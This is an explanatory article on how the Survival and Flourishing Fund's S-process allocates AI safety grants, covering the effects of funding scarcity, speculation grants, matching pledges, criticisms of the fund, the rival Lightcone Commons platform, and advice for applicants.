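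Recommenders can fill some of this gap, because SFF lets them publish their own initial and final inputs if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it and respect applicants' privacy. Mowshowitz has published long lists of organisations he likes as recommendations to other donors. He gives his reasons and level of confidence, but not his curves. He also leaves out organisations without saying so when his full opinion would not help them, so readers cannot tell whether he rejected an organisation or lacked the time or information to judge it.

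One reason for this reticence is Mowshowitz's worry that other donors would copy a negative judgement he had formed quickly and might have got wrong. Another is that explaining a decision in detail helps future applicants imitate whatever impressed the recommender, as happened after Mowshowitz published his list in 2021. Applicants do receive some feedback privately.

After the 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations for further funding. Benjamin Todd, who served on the Main Track that year, said the list contained organisations that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger. He warned that the list was not very reliable, because recommenders had put less effort into estimates at that level of funding.

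### From surplus to scarcity

Mowshowitz wrote his original criticism when SFF had more money than its recommenders wanted to spend. He found the opposite in 2024, when SFF received more than twice as many applications, their quality was higher, and several organisations wanted more than a recommender's entire budget. In 2025 he saw even more strong applications, many from organisations outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. Tallinn described SFF's funds as "ridiculously contested" when explaining why it had introduced matching pledges.

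Todd's account of 2024 supports this. He estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and Todd thought that, as a result, organisations in those areas faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round.

Scarcity raises the cutoff, which changes how much an applicant gains by impressing a recommender. In the formula for grant size, a 1% rise in the last useful dollar always increases the grant by 1%. A small percentage rise in the first-dollar value, *v*, increases the grant by *c*/(*v* − *c*) times that percentage, where *c* is the cutoff. That factor is 0.11 when the cutoff is a tenth of the first-dollar value, and 4 when it is four fifths. The table shows the effect of 10% rises for an organisation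 with a first-dollar value of 10 and a last useful dollar of $200,000.

| Cutoff | Grant | With *L* 10% higher | With *v* 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180,000 | $198,000 | $182,000 |
| 5 | $100,000 | $110,000 | $109,000 |
| 8 | $40,000 | $44,000 | $55,000 |

This simplified illustration uses the old straight-line curve and holds the cutoff fixed, although the cutoff would rise if many applicants became more convincing at once. But it helps explain why request size mattered so much in 2021. When money is plentiful, an applicant that has passed the basic tests gains little from being better and a lot from appearing able to spend more. A recommender's enthusiasm matters much more when money is scarce.

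In 2024 Mowshowitz knew he could not fund all the organisations he was most excited about, so he spent little further time on any that did not quickly give him a reason to add it to that group. Scarce funding therefore makes a padded budget less useful relative to real quality, but it also makes a quick, trusted signal more valuable. An outsider whose merits take several hours to understand may do worse than in 2021, when being better than nothing was often enough.

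Scarcity also led him to reverse part of his earlier advice. He gave less weight to large grants for organisations that could make a strong case to other donors, such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, and MIRI. He favoured groups that would struggle to explain themselves elsewhere. An applicant that is easy to understand can therefore receive a smaller grant when a recommender thinks this way.

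The supply of money has since grown again. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the 2026 Main Round, from which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its advance estimate. The results do not include the recommenders' cutoffs, so it is unclear whether the new money made grants easier to get or requests grew just as fast. Mowshowitz expected more donations from employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as they became able to sell their shares. If money again grows faster than the supply of good applications, the size of a request will regain some of its old importance, though recommenders now have better value curves to limit its effect.

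## The fund's rules and what they mean for applicants

Habryka is proud of the S-process he helped build but thinks SFF runs it badly. In 2026 he told Chen that the fund's managers were risk-averse and had too many opinions about which grants to allow. Most of his complaints concern how applicants get into a round, what recommenders have to read, how often rounds take place and whom SFF refuses to fund.

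He was planning a rival platform at the time, which gave him a reason to find fault. But he was also criticising a fund that supports his own organisation. SFF's 2026 results include $3,682,000 for Lightcone, most of it from Moskovitz.

### The application and the annual round

According to Habryka, applicants have to give answers in three forms, a Google document, and the general application, and can lose a grant if they forget something. Chen, who had applied on behalf of his funding platform, Manifund, called it the most complicated application he had ever seen. Zach, a Main Track recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* after serving in 2026, thinks the form wastes applicants' time and deters some promising projects from applying.

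Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corporation, replied to Zach in the comments that the speculation grant request is part of the same Google form as the main application, and that applicants can leave the question about urgency blank. He defended the form's length, saying a shorter one would bring in more low-effort applications to compete for recommenders' attention. But a long form favours organisations with staff to fill it in. Another commenter, used to US National Institutes of Health applications of over 100 pages, found SFF's much easier, though repetitive.

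Habryka also objects that SFF wants every recommender to read every application, when people could specialise in what they know. But SFF requires only a skim. In 2026, recommenders had to skim about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, and form opinions on 50. If the twelve recommenders planned for the three tracks had each evaluated only 50, spread evenly across the applications, each application would have had about three evaluators.

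Zach says SFF asked recommenders to score their interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. He thinks he read no application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI summaries. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Zach's specific criticisms and says the process was breaking down under the number of applications, but he still views SFF positively overall. Zach guesses that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

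SFF ran two rounds a year until 2023 and has run one main round a year since. For 2026 it set an application deadline of 22 April, with recommendations due in September and payment by the end of the year, so a successful applicant could wait eight months for the money. An organisation that applied a day late would have to wait for the next round and, if SFF keeps the same calendar, might not be paid until December 2027, twenty months after applying.

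### Speculation grants

A speculation grant can support an applicant during part of the wait. In February 2025 SFF had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. Ethan says speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. Chen praised the speed of these grants and SFF's practice of giving unrestricted money.

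Speculators have a reason to back organisations that recommenders in the main round will value. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 gives away $50,000 and has $150,000 left. After the next round, the software uses the recommenders' value curves to estimate what the grant was worth, counting the most valuable dollar in the round as $1. If the estimate is $33,000 and Tallinn chooses to replenish budgets at three times the estimated value, the speculator gets $99,000 back and has $249,000. A speculator can still support something the recommenders are unlikely to value, but will probably have less to give next time.

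Speculation grants vary greatly in size. Of the 80 recipients in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results, 71 had a speculation grant, 42 of them for $20,000 or less. A grant that small secures a place in the round but covers few salaries. A research group at the Australian National University, by contrast, kept a speculation grant of $480,000 after receiving a recommendation of only $32,000 in the main round.

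Habryka wants to end the requirement for a speculation grant. When he described the grant as compulsory in the announcement of his new platform, a commenter pointed out that recommenders can add applications without one. Habryka softened his wording, but said he still wouldn't tell applicants that the grants were optional in any meaningful way. SFF says such additions are rare, which supports him.

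### Advocacy groups and talk of violence

SFF's decision to block all speculation grants to advocacy organisations in the 2026 round finally led Habryka to start his own platform. By his account, about 25 organisations had heard that they would get money through the normal process before SFF changed its mind. He guessed that this delayed $5–6 million, then gave a wider range of $3–10 million, or $120,000 to $400,000 per organisation. If Ethan's $8 million leaves out the blocked grants, SFF stopped about a quarter to just over half of what speculators wanted to give that spring.

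Zach also describes confusing new eligibility policies, some meant to avoid funding many "advocacy" projects. He says they wasted evaluation time and left applicants uncertain. Another recommender endorsed his post but held off discussing one unnamed subject because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a final policy in September.

Ethan's reply to Zach doesn't mention advocacy, and neither Critch nor SFF appears to have explained the decision publicly. One possible reason is that US law restricts how charities pay for lobbying, and SFF makes most speculation grants through a donor-advised fund, a type of charitable account. But SFF's published rules for 2026 don't exclude advocacy, and SFF specifically invited it in its climate and animal welfare rounds.

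Some advocacy groups did eventually receive money. SFF's 2026 results include $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems, and $38,000 for its German branch. Three policy groups (the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode) received a combined $2.9 million in 2025 but are not on the 2026 list. They may not have applied, or recommenders may have preferred other organisations. A late grant can also do harm, since a group that expects money in May and receives it in December has to pay its staff some other way for seven months.

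Habryka's other example is a recent rule against advocating violence. He says SFF permanently bans anyone who does something that even remotely looks like it, including telling a joke in which a fictional character advocates violence. SFF has good reason not to fund incitement, which could hurt people and discredit its other grantees. But if the rule is as broad as Habryka describes, a writer couldn't know which jokes would break it, and a wrong guess could end their chances of SFF funding. Writers would be safest avoiding the subject. Anyone who wanted to harm an organisation could also search its old posts for a violation.

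How serious this is depends on the rule's exact wording, which does not appear in SFF's published 2026 rules. Habryka named no one who had lost money under the rule, and his information about how applications enter a round was out of date. His account is enough reason for applicants to ask SFF what the rule covers, but not to assume that every dark joke would disqualify them.

### Matching pledges

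Tallinn describes matching pledges as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely and says applicants are free to ignore the option. Under SFF's rules, an applicant who opts in states how much it wants first as an ordinary grant and how much it hopes to raise from other donors. Applicants who ignore the option give up the boost in the simulation.

The software first calculates what each organisation would receive without matching. It then compares the value of that money alone with its value combined with the expected outside donations, and scales up the organisation's curves by the ratio. Suppose an organisation's first dollar has a value of 10, the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000, and the cutoff is 5. The organisation would ordinarily get $100,000. If it asks for all its funding as a pledge, with the funder giving one dollar for each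 dollar it raises, including another $100,000 from donors makes the total value a third higher. Scaling the curve up by a third raises the recommendation to $125,000, if the software predicts that the organisation will claim the whole pledge and the cutoff stays the same.

The organisation then has to raise $125,000 to collect the full amount. If it raises only $60,000, it gets $60,000 from the funder, which is less than the ordinary grant would have been. It also has to claim at least $10,000 in matching funds in a quarter to receive a payment.

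A donation can count even if the donor promised it before SFF announced the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards. So an organisation with reliable donors can gain weight in the simulation for money it would have received anyway, while a newcomer takes a real risk. Zach suspects most recommenders did not understand how their curves treated pledges, and says SFF explained the details only at the very end.

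### Lightcone Commons

Habryka had already used the S-process outside SFF in the 2023 Lightspeed Grants round, which Tallinn also funded. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* offered applicants fast "venture grants", which SFF speculators could make from their existing budgets. Habryka says Lightspeed focused on giving applicants a good experience. His new platform is meant mainly for donors.

He told Chen that he hoped to distribute about $10 million in a first round in August 2026. The platform opened under the name Lightcone Commons. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, announced a larger first round of $15–25 million, with applications due by 22 August and recommendations by about 22 October. Further rounds would follow every three months.

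| | SFF main round, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year | Every three months |
| Deadline to recommendations | About five months | About two months |
| Entry | Speculation grant, or a recommender adds the application | Any application |
| Application form | Long | Four required sections |
| Evaluators' reading | Skim every application with a speculation grant | Choose what to read |
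| Individual applicants | Need a fiscal sponsor | Can apply directly |
| Matching pledges | Extra weight in the software | No special treatment |

Donors on Lightcone Commons cannot block each other's grants. They can pay recipients directly or through Habryka's nonprofit and company, but Habryka can refuse to handle a particular payment. He also selects the evaluators, except any that donors bring with them. The platform therefore removes SFF's restrictions but still leaves a lot to his judgement.

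Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%, with discounts for large donors. An evaluator who persuades a donor to give another $1 million through them earns $20,000. The 2% fee pays for work that takes far longer than people expect, but it also gives evaluators a reason to please donors and to recommend spending the money now.

### Advice for applicants

An AI safety organisation that wants SFF money should apply well before the deadline, because it needs to find a speculator as well as a recommender. SFF says early applications have a better chance of a speculation grant, and it publishes the names of 18 speculators, six of them with email addresses. SFF's rule favours what one recommender is excited about, so a specific case that strongly convinces one person is better than one that everybody mildly likes. The application should open with its main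 claim and best evidence, where someone skimming 200 applications will see them.

The budget should explain what each further amount would pay for. An organisation might write that $120,000 would keep two researchers for a year, the next $80,000 would pay for computing, and anything more would go into reserves. Recommenders can draw a curve directly from this. Without this detail, they may guess badly. In 2026, one experienced recommender initially assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million, and raised the limit for some only after Zach objected. An applicant that could use more should explain how, but shouldn't invent plans to grow, since Mowshowitz marked organisations down for doing so in 2024.

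If someone finds an error in the application, the organisation should correct it promptly and explain what changes. Leaving an error uncorrected damaged ALLFED's reputation with its critics more than the error itself did, though one case isn't enough to conclude that openness usually helps.

Relying on one annual round for payroll is unwise for any organisation, because SFF's recommendations for the same organisation can change greatly from year to year, and a growing share may depend on raising money elsewhere.

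| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 | $135,000, plus $357,000 pledge |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $527,000, plus $38,000 pledge | $432,000, plus $650,000 pledge |
| ILINA Program | Not listed | $369,000 | $121,000, plus $459,000 pledge |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 | Not listed |

The ILINA Program, an AI safety organisation in Kenya, got a larger total in 2026 than in 2025, but the guaranteed part fell by two thirds. An organisation should leave a matching pledge out of its salary budget until the outside donations arrive.

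Applying to Lightcone Commons as well gives an organisation more chances each year, but Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both it and the SFF. *Closing the LTFF* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund has moved almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, which narrows the choice of funders. For smaller projects, Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, open to individuals, and *Find Funding Fast* (2026) recommends BlueDot's Rapid Grants and AISTOF for their speed.

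### When honesty costs money

Much of this advice suits both an honest applicant and one who only wants the largest grant, but the two would set the top of the budget differently. An honest applicant sets it at the point where more money would do little good, even though the grant-size formula gives more for a higher figure. Exaggerating is riskier than it was in 2021, but it may still bring a larger grant on average.

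Their incentives also differ over funding from other sources. Zach thinks recommenders pay too little attention to how long an applicant's savings will last and whether Good Ventures would fund the applicant anyway. If he is right, an applicant loses little by having large reserves and may gain by not mentioning them. An honest applicant discloses its reserves and any likely funding from Good Ventures, and doesn't ask a committed donor to delay a gift just so that it counts towards a matching pledge.

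Restrictions on advocacy create a similar temptation to relabel work. If SFF treats campaigning less favourably than research, a campaign group can improve its chances by calling its work education or policy analysis. A group that describes its work plainly may then lose a speculation grant to one that does the same work but labels it differently.
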